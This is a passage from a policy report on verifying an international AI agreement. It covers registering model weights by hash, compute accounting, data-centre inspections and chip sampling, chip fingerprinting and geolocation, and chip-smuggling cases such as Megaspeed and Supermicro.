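The parties would also have to agree on which computation to count. The EU includes computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. It excludes tests of the finished model and failed experiments. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, it also excludes the training of the larger model. This exclusion would be risky in a treaty because a distilled model could have a small compute figure while depending on a very large training run. Each model's entry should therefore name any model it was distilled from, as the entry above does.

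*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) suggests a format for the training records. The developer signs statements about the data, code, software, settings, chip type, and start and end times, and ties them to the hash of the finished model file. This prevents anyone from attaching the statements to a different model, but a developer can still sign false statements.

### What a hash shows

The hash commitments that cryptographic escrow uses for whole declarations would also suit model weights. There would be four steps:

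1. The developer saves the weights in a format that the agreement specifies.
2. It uses a hash function to compute a code from the file and a secret random number.
3. It gives the code to the other parties, and they record the time they received it.
4. In a dispute, inspectors put the file and the random number through the same function on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the two codes.

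If the codes match, the file existed when the parties received the code, and nobody has changed any of its weights since. The match does not show how much training the model had, who trained it or what it can do.

The codes should be due on the cut-off date itself. If the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for registers of chips also applied to models, a developer with 100,000 H100e could start a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on the first day, finish it in 116 days and submit the new model's code in time. A same-day deadline is practical because a computer can hash a terabyte in minutes, and developers can submit the rest of the entry later.

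Any change to the file produces an unrelated code. If a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training it a little more for a particular purpose, the new file won't match the register even if the weights have barely changed. Compression also changes the code. Storing a trillion weights in half a byte each instead of one byte reduces the file from a terabyte to 500 gigabytes, although the model may behave much as before. So an inspector who finds an unlisted code has not necessarily found an illegal model. The developer would have to show how it made the file from a registered one, for example by repeating the compression in front of inspectors.

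Identical copies of a model's weights have the same hash, so hashes do not help inspectors count them. A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Wiping a drive in front of witnesses shows only that this drive is now empty, whereas destroying a missile in front of them leaves one fewer missile.

Limiting access to chips is a more practical way to keep a model out of use, but it would not prevent small-scale use. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fits in the memory of 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that the MIRI draft lets owners keep undeclared. A state that had promised to delete such a model could keep a copy and run it for a small number of users without a covered cluster.

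### Deployed, internal, unfinished and published models

Deployed models, which companies offer to customers while keeping the weights private, are easy to identify because their names are public. It is harder to confirm that the service runs the registered weights. Inspectors could send the same questions to the service and to the registered file and compare the answers. Cryptographic methods can also prove that an answer came from a committed model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that recent systems can prove a whole generated answer at once, whereas earlier ones proved a single step of the model's calculation. Companies update their services often, and each version would need its own code.

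Internal models are harder because outsiders may not know they exist. An exemption for old models gives developers a reason to declare them, since undeclared models would lose the exemption. But a company might not want to declare a model that showed how far ahead it was, or that a foreign intelligence agency would want to steal. The agreement could let the company submit only the hash at first and reveal the rest of the entry before using the model more widely. The other parties would then know that the model existed without knowing its details.

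It is unclear whether a half-trained model counts as an existing model. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a failure. If a checkpoint counts as an old model under the MIRI draft, any further training of it is post-training. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would use up the post-training allowance of 10²³ FLOP in 17 minutes, effectively ending the run. Letting developers finish their runs would be less harsh on them, but it would reward whoever had started the largest run just before the cut-off date.

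The strict rule also removes the incentive to declare an unfinished model finished, because the same cap would apply either way. The register would need only the latest checkpoint of each run and the FLOP used so far. The EU avoided the question by giving extra time only to models already on the market. It asked developers whose models were still in training on 2 August 2025 to tell its AI Office if they expected difficulty complying.

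Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download because the developers have published them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the MIRI draft's limit for new models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using such models, and aim only to prevent large modifications. Inspectors can easily establish a published model's age, since many people have dated copies and anyone can compute the hash. But a list of where the copies are would be pointless. It would make more sense for the agreement's technical body to compile a single global list of published models than for every state to declare the same files.

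A developer might also present an illegal new model as a variant of an old public one, because users make more fine-tuned and compressed versions than any register could track. Inspectors would have to compare the weights directly, since the weights of a lightly fine-tuned copy usually stay close to those of the original, while those of a model trained from scratch do not.

### Proving a model's age and origin

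The best evidence that a model's weights existed before the cut-off date is a hash of them that the other parties received before that date. Developers could start depositing hashes with a trusted third party now, before any agreement exists. For open-weight models, public release is nearly as good. If a model was deployed without releasing its weights, the deployment proves only that a product of that name existed. Customers' saved conversations might help, since inspectors could run the old prompts on the registered weights and check whether the answers were similar.

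The origin of a model's weights is harder to prove than their age. A developer might declare a modest training run but submit weights that had received ten times as much training, so inspectors need a way to connect the weights to the run. In one method, called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints along with the data used between them. Inspectors then repeat a few segments of the training and check that each one ends at the next checkpoint. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later research found ways to forge logs that pass this check using less computation than honest training.

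Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors repeat the training segments in a data centre that both sides trust. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a week on 1,600 H100s, so checking dozens of models would require a large facility. They also propose that chips occasionally save a signed snapshot of their memory during training. The developer would then have to show that its account of the run is the only feasible one that would produce those snapshots. They estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away.

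Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, considerably reduced the overhead of such records. Their software records a short fingerprint of the weights after every training step and links the fingerprints in a chain, much as Perry and Zhukov do with warhead records. It also repeats a random sample of steps during training to check that they followed the declared procedure. If it repeats 1% of them, a developer who falsifies a single step has a 99% chance of escaping that check, but one who falsifies 500 has only a 0.7% chance. The fingerprint is meant to stop a developer from making a large change in just a few steps.

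In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system detected nearly all substitutions of training data that were large enough to matter. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a finished model while preserving its fingerprint, and the system detected every attempt they reported. But today's largest models have hundreds of times more weights, and training them takes many thousands of chips, while the tests used one or two. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot take apart the disguised program that signs the records, which is risky to assume of a government, though reasonable for a university laboratory.

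Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that every training step was correct, but they are currently far too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per step for a model with 10 million weights, and a trillion-weight model is 100,000 times larger. *OVIG* (2026) also says such proofs take a lot of computation and are hard to use for routine training of large models.

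A narrower proof is more practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that the weights behind a hash reach a claimed score on chosen texts, without revealing the weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the computation needed for such a proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. The proof would show that a hash in the register belongs to a working model rather than a file of random numbers, but not when or how the developer trained the model.

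Liu and Sharma's fingerprints and the chip snapshots must be in place during training, so they cannot help with models finished before an agreement begins. Inspectors of those models would depend on whatever the developers had kept. Old checkpoints could still be informative, because a model temporarily fits recent training data better than older data. Statistical tests can use this to estimate the order of the training data, but Liu and Sharma found that these tests often miss undeclared data.

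Companies that want their current models to qualify as old could prepare by hashing their logs and checkpoints as they create them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a simple ledger of this kind, which links the training data to the finished weights. Such a ledger would stop a developer from inventing a training history to suit the agreement after learning its terms, though it does not prove that each step was correct.

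### Checking the list against computing capacity

Even perfect records of the declared models would not reveal a missing one. To look for it, inspectors can compare the declared training with what the declared chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting, and it works like a material balance:

unexplained computation = total capacity − declared training − inference − research − idle time

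Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100e, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second. Over the 180 days before the cut-off date, they could perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The state might account for this capacity as follows, with invented shares:

| Use | Share of capacity | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 45% | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Inference for customers | 35% | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
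| Research experiments | 15% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Repairs and idle time | 5% | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |

The unexplained remainder is zero only if inspectors believe all four lines. The declared models account for less than half of the capacity. If research actually used 5% and the other 10% went into a secret model, that model would have received about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 40 times as much as DeepSeek-R1.

Small errors could also hide undeclared training. An error of 1% of total capacity is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train four models like DeepSeek-R1. The 30% margin that the EU allows, applied only to the declared training, would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 210 runs at the MIRI draft's limit. A single run at that limit would take the whole cluster less than three hours, or 0.06% of the period. Compute accounting could therefore reveal that a state had left out one of its largest models, but it could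 not enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

Chips are also often busy without performing many useful operations. Baker and colleagues report that chips achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their top speed, depending on the task, hardware and software. Inference in particular can occupy a chip for hours while using little of its arithmetic capacity. A balance in FLOP would then show a large gap even if the state had done nothing wrong.

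One solution is to count chip-hours, the unit cloud companies already use to bill customers. The example cluster had 432 million chip-hours in 180 days, and the declared training runs would have needed 194 million at the assumed speed. But a state could falsely claim that inefficient software halved that speed. The same runs would then account for 389 million chip-hours, or 90% of the total, which could hide a second set of models as large as the first.

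Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume efficient training and make the state explain any extra hours. This would catch a state that falsely blames inefficient training, but it would also cast suspicion on honest developers with poor software. Their other methods use sensors to measure the chips' power use, or to check that each task has the expected pattern of power use and data traffic. Sensors could make the account more precise after the agreement begins, but they cannot measure how the chips were used in the months before it.

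For those months, inspectors would need business records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's computing use from allocation logs and compare the total with the hours they billed. When a developer rents its chips, the developer and the cloud company both have records of the work, so a secret training run would have to be missing from both sets of records or disguised as something else. A company such as Google, which trains models on its own chips, may have only its internal records.

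The period covered would also have to go back further than 180 days, since a state could hide a model it had trained a year earlier. Some models are trained outside the state that holds them. A government that had stolen a rival's weights could leave them off its list, and its compute account would still balance.

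## Inspecting declared sites and confirming the count

Compute accounting starts from the number of chips a state has declared, so it is only as accurate as that number. To confirm the number, inspectors would have to visit the declared sites. US officials already make similar visits abroad to check whether exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how these officials could inspect a data centre, and most of the procedure would suit a baseline inspection.

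### A visit to a data centre

Suppose inspectors are visiting Eastfield, the invented 20,000-chip site from the sample register entry. The operator first sends them a rack map, a list of serial numbers, delivery records and the names of the staff who will escort them. The inspectors compare these with the register, so they arrive knowing which chip should be in which rack. US officials often lack this information, because export filings show the total a buyer has received over the years rather than what a site holds now. Only data centres in one pre-approval programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

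Baker recommends that chip inspections often take place at short notice and at random times. Every declared site will expect a baseline inspection, but an operator who knows the exact day can borrow chips from another site to make up a shortfall, unless the parties freeze chip movements or inspect neighbouring sites at the same time.

On arrival, the inspectors check their escorts' identities and post someone at each loading door. They walk round the building with the site diagram and look into every room large enough for a rack, including the storerooms. Then they count the racks. With eight chips in a typical H100 or A100 server and four servers in a rack, Eastfield's 19,850 installed chips should fill about 620 racks. Two people could count these in a morning. They would notice if a hall were half empty, but not if chips had been removed from inside a server.

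To find missing chips, the inspectors have to open some of the servers. They draw serial numbers at random from the register, and the operator must produce those chips. The draw should happen after the inspectors arrive, since an operator who knew the numbers in advance could make sure those chips were present. To prevent either side from biasing the sample, each can submit a hash commitment to a secret random number and reveal the number only when both have committed. The two numbers together determine the draw.

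The operator moves customers' work off each chosen server and shuts the server down, so the inspectors see hardware but no data. Once a server is open, inspectors should read all eight chips, which takes little extra time.

Inspectors should also choose some racks at random and check that the chips in them are in the register. This can reveal undeclared chips inside the building, which a sample drawn from the register cannot. Afterwards they report which serial numbers they confirmed, what did not match and how the operator explained it.

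### How many chips to check

Suppose a state declares N chips, of which D are missing, and the inspectors accept a probability b of failing to notice. They need to check approximately this many chips:

n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

The chance that any one missing chip escapes a sample of n is 1 − n/N, so the chance that all D of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. With 100,000 declared chips, 1,000 missing and a 5% risk of failure:

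n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) = 100,000 × (1 − 0.997009) ≈ 299

Checking 300 chips therefore gives the inspectors a 95% chance of drawing at least one that the operator cannot produce. Reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 1% takes only 160 more. But the sample has to grow quickly as the number of missing chips falls:

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of detection | Time for that many H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
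|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 300 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | 2,950 | 117 days |
| 17 | 16,200 | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 95,000 | 32 years |

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) makes the same point about audits in general. An auditor who checks a tenth of the items has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is just one.

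The right sample size therefore depends on how many chips a violator would need. Inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to check thousands of chips, because they would want to detect the loss of 100. If an agreement set its ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,000 missing H100s would take more than three years to reach it, and a sample of 300 might be enough.

Inspectors also have to decide whether to define the shortfall they want to detect as a share of the declared stock or as a number of chips. About 300 checks give a 95% chance of detecting a 1% shortfall, whether the state has declared 20,000 chips or five million. But 1% of five million is 50,000 chips, enough for a very large cluster. If only 1,000 of the five million were missing, 300 checks would have a 6% chance of detecting the shortfall, and inspectors would need about 15,000 checks to raise that to 95%.

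Large samples are practical only if the test leaves the chips intact. *TPAD* (2015), which deals with hidden changes to a chip's circuits, gives the example of a batch of 100,000 chips, 50 of which have been altered. If the test destroys each chip tested, inspectors would have to destroy 8% of the batch for a 99% chance of finding an altered one.

Sampling declared chips cannot show whether a declaration is complete, however large the sample, because inspectors draw the serial numbers from the register and cannot select a chip that is missing from it. Finding undeclared chips requires outside records, such as the import figures that revealed Megaspeed's gap, or inspections of undeclared sites.

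### Identifying a chip

The sampling formula assumes that inspectors can tell a declared chip from a substitute. The quickest method is to read the serial number printed on the hardware, but anyone can copy a label. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. Inspectors should therefore check the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

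A stronger method, called attestation, uses a secret key stored on the chip. The inspectors' computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature against the maker's records. The random number is new each time, so an old reply can't be reused. Inspectors could read the printed numbers on every sampled chip and use attestation to confirm a subset of those numbers.

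Attestation requires trust in the company that issued the keys, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would be relying on Nvidia, and American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, also explain that Nvidia did not design its system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. A state with good laboratories might be able to read a key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, then put it in a decoy that responds to attestation requests in place of the real chip.

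Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical fingerprint instead. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and the differences slightly affect the timing of their circuits. The test makes many parts of a chip try to add one to a shared counter at the same time, and records the order in which they succeed. This order depends on both the chip and a number called a seed. The inspectors choose the seed, so the owner cannot simply replay an earlier result.

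Tee and Happel tested 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, using two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the reference and the other two as the test. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs identified it every time, although with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

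At 98.8% accuracy, one run on each of 300 sampled chips would produce about four false mismatches, so inspectors would need to repeat the test before accusing anyone. It is unclear whether the fingerprints would remain distinct among 100,000 chips instead of 24, or whether a chip's fingerprint would stay the same after the chip is shipped or run at a different temperature. Tee and Happel also do not know whether a skilled opponent could simulate a chip's fingerprint.

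In their scheme, manufacturers record the fingerprints before selling the chips. The millions of chips that a baseline would cover have already been sold, so inspectors would have to take the fingerprints during the first visit. These fingerprints could not show where a chip came from, but inspectors could use them to recognise it on later visits. The test takes about three seconds, and many chips can run it at once.

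### Seals, cameras and return requests

A count is valid only for the day of the visit unless inspectors can tell what has moved since. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in their data centres. Cameras at the loading doors would be enough to show whole racks leaving, without filming customers' equipment. But someone could carry out a single chip in a rucksack, so inspectors would also want numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a server.

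Operators will have to break some of those seals to replace faulty chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American computing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% each year. At that rate, Eastfield would replace 90 chips a year. The operator could log each replacement and keep the faulty chip until the next inspection.

Camera footage can also be faked, since AI can now generate convincing video in real time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests placing each camera within view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. The cameras would sign their footage with a key stored in their hardware. Nuclear inspectors can also combine cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around a guarded item, so a cheat would have to deceive both systems at once.

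Inspectors could also ask owners to send them chips. Under one proposal, US officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Anyone who had sent the chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. If a register listed a million chips, 300 requests a year would add about 7% to the replacements owners already make. Under a treaty, the chips would have to go to an office that both sides trusted. Staff there would need to test each chip, because an owner might send a different one with the right label.

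### Checking location by signal delay

Between visits, inspectors can check a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2

We divide by two because the signal travels both ways. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. That is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia but rules out Hainan, an island in China's far south, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres. Replies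 to several landmarks narrow the area further.

A slow reply proves little, because the chip's owner can delay it or the network may be busy. If inspectors allowed for this by accepting replies of up to 25 milliseconds, a chip in Hainan with a direct fibre line to Singapore could pass. The landmarks that time the replies therefore need to be close to the declared sites. They also need protection, because anyone who controlled one could falsify the times.

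Fingerprints would prevent a decoy from answering with a stolen key, but they are currently too slow for measuring distance from response time. Tee and Happel's test takes about 2.9 seconds. If its duration varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in the distance would be more than 4,000 kilometres. An owner who found a way to run the test faster could use the time saved to make a distant chip appear closer.

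Unlike sampling, signal checks could cover every connected chip every day. However, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts their precision at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The checks could show that a chip was still near Eastfield, but not that it was in the hall listed in the register. They also miss chips in storage, in transit or on a network with no outside connection. A military cluster would probably be on such a network, and the owner of smuggled chips would have good reason to use one.

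### CSET's comparison of methods

In 2026 three CSET researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five types of method for locating exported chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning (GPS), signal delay and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Feldgoise explains their findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

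CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is more favourable to mail-in inspections and rates random return requests as highly effective. CSET's assessment favours using mailed chips to supplement visits, at least until the staff who receive them can reliably detect substitutes.

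The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. Feldgoise still considers signal-delay checks seriously limited and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

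For a baseline, inspectors would have to reverse the order, visiting first and then possibly using signal-delay checks to make later visits less frequent. CSET was looking for the cheapest way to catch smugglers, and a missed chip is tolerable if the method catches many others. An agreement between states needs an accurate starting count that includes chips in storage and chips too old for attestation. The declaring state also has more money and skill than a smuggler for extracting keys or laying private cables.

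### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of these checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the draft would allow facility inspections, company statements or signal-delay checks.

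Critics of the bill doubt that tracking would work or reveal much. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, and that location doesn't show who is using a chip, since one in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is a strong objection to relying on location for export controls, but it matters less for a baseline, because the register would record where the chips are and the operator would keep separate records of who rents them.

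The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

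The estimated cost is low for an industry of this size. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates of less than $1 million for the software update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or up to $12.5 million a year. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but the attestation it depends on reportedly works only on the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the older H100 and H200. Researchers have, however, demonstrated a basic signal-delay check on H100s.

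Foreign buyers may object to tracking even if it works. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reported that China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supports the US bill of that name and points out that the bill's text does not require a kill switch. This answers the fear of remote shutdown, but a Chinese buyer might still not want the US government to know where its chips are, and could buy from Huawei instead. An agreement could reduce that problem by giving both governments control of the landmarks and access to the same results.

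The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. His was the last approval needed to include it, but Congress has not yet passed the package. Even if Congress does, the chip bill would cover only exported chips, while most of the world's new AI computing power is inside the United States. China would be unlikely to accept checks on its own data centres unless American ones were checked too.

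## Accounting for chips already shipped and resold

Inspectors at a declared site can confirm the chips in the register. To find out how many chips a state should have declared, the other parties have to start at the factories and follow the chips through every later sale. The account they would draw up resembles the IAEA's material balance:

unaccounted chips = production + imports − exports − scrap − declared stock

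Suppose a state made 100,000 chips, imported 500,000, exported 50,000, scrapped 10,000 and declared 520,000. Then 20,000 chips are missing.

The equation is less useful for a state that receives smuggled chips. Its import records don't include them, so if it also leaves them out of its declaration, the remainder is zero and nothing looks wrong. If it declares them, the remainder is negative. The chips show up as missing in the accounts of the country they passed through, where customs recorded their arrival but not their departure. The parties therefore need to balance all countries' accounts together, because chips missing from one country may explain undocumented chips in another.

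Each type of chip needs its own balance. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so an owner who secretly replaced 1,000 B200s with 1,000 H100s would have the right number of chips but would be missing capacity equal to 1,500 H100s.

The records also have to use the same dates. The world's stock grew by roughly 15 million H100e in 2025, or about 1.2 million a month. If designers counted chips when they shipped them and owners counted them on arrival a month later, the world account would be short by about 1.2 million H100e. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled to China by the end of that year.

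### Who holds the records

No single company can trace a chip from the factory to its current owner, so the parties would have to combine records from many companies.

| Record holder | What it can count | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|
| Foundries, which make the logic dies | Working dies of each design | The customer may be a front for someone else |
| Memory makers | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sold to each buyer | Buyers can stockpile or resell them |
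| Packaging firms | Finished processors | Someone may reuse parts that failed a test |
| Chip designers | Serial numbers and first buyers | The first buyer is often a server maker or distributor |
| Server makers | Which chips are in each server, and who bought it | The buyer may lie about who it is |
| Distributors | The next buyer | The distributor may be part of the scheme |
| Customs offices | Declared contents, value and destination | Labels can be false, and goods can leave again |
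| Owners and scrap dealers | Chips in use, resold or broken | A second-hand sale may leave no public record |

The records are best near the factories, because few firms make the parts and each firm's figures can be checked against another's. If a packaging firm received 6 million memory stacks and reported making 900,000 processors with six stacks each, it should have 600,000 stacks left. If it has fewer, it may have made processors it did not report. But even a foundry can misjudge its customer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most AI chips, was under investigation in mid-2025 for its role in producing chips for Huawei.

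Chips become harder to trace once they are in servers. Smuggling can even start with a domestic sale, for which the seller has no reason to ask for an export licence.

The owner of Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of Hao Global's chips as having reached China.

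A designer may also lose track of a customer it has stopped supplying. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Epoch AI's notes list Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers, so an intermediary could have sold Megaspeed the later chips.

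Customs records can also misstate what a shipment contains or fail to show where it ends up. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys. Dell and Supermicro servers went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia. The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025) reports that Singapore's home affairs minister did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, and that his government had started investigating because of an anonymous tip.

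Small consignments are especially easy to miss. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

The country where the chips end up sometimes has the best records. Chinese tax invoices showed that Sharetronic had obtained about 300 servers with banned chips and sold them to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. A government that wanted to declare its smuggled chips could search such invoices far more thoroughly than foreign investigators can.

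Claims that chips were scrapped are hard to confirm because broken hardware has value. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet GamersNexus, found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead Nvidia cards. This supports the MIRI draft's rule that broken chips count until officials certify their destruction.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

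The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to explain a gap between chips imported and chips located, even after several governments have started looking. Megaspeed had imported 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by the Thai news outlet Thairath. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell series, which includes the B200. Nvidia accounted for about 86,000 of the GPUs during its own visits. *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that US officials had also noticed Megaspeed importing more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold.

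Electricity use is another check on where the chips are. Epoch AI converts the missing 50,000 chips to about 111,000 H100e. At 0.7 kilowatts each, they would need nearly 80 megawatts, more than four times the 18 megawatts that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, leased from one data-centre company. If the chips were running in Southeast Asia, there should be a large electricity bill, but the absence of one would not prove that they had gone to China, because they could be sitting unused in a warehouse.

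Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Singapore's police began investigating in February 2025 and concluded a year later that they had insufficient evidence of an offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive. The US Commerce Department started its own inquiry in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead what it called a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs.

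Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was working with customs to establish whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). A baseline would need that answer for every large importer, and the Malaysian government did not yet have it for one that had attracted attention for more than a year.

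Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November. The listing restricts new purchases but does not locate chips already bought, and it may complicate the census. DayOne, which owns the 18-megawatt site, is now moving to end the lease, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). If Speedmatrix has to leave, thousands of chips may move while auditors are still counting them.

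### Supermicro and other prosecutions

The largest case involves about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. According to the US indictment, as Epoch AI describes it, employees sold them to a front company in Southeast Asia that could not have stored or used so many, and brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, from April and May 2025. Epoch AI believes the front company and Megaspeed are different firms.

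One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. He had helped stage the dummy servers that a US official inspected in December 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges and is due to stand trial in March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026), so prosecutors' figures may change.

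Other cases are still growing. In July 2026, Singapore brought new charges against people connected with Aperia, a group of cloud companies, and charged four companies with fraud offences, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore charged another executive in November over 917 servers. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300.

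At the end of November, the server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia a system that was later found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte could use its records to identify where the system had gone first, but only after someone had found it.

### Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips

Estimates of smuggling draw on such cases. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026, using one model of how many chips leave legitimate supply chains and another of how many chips dealers sell in China. In principle both measure the same quantity, since nearly every smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and be sold.

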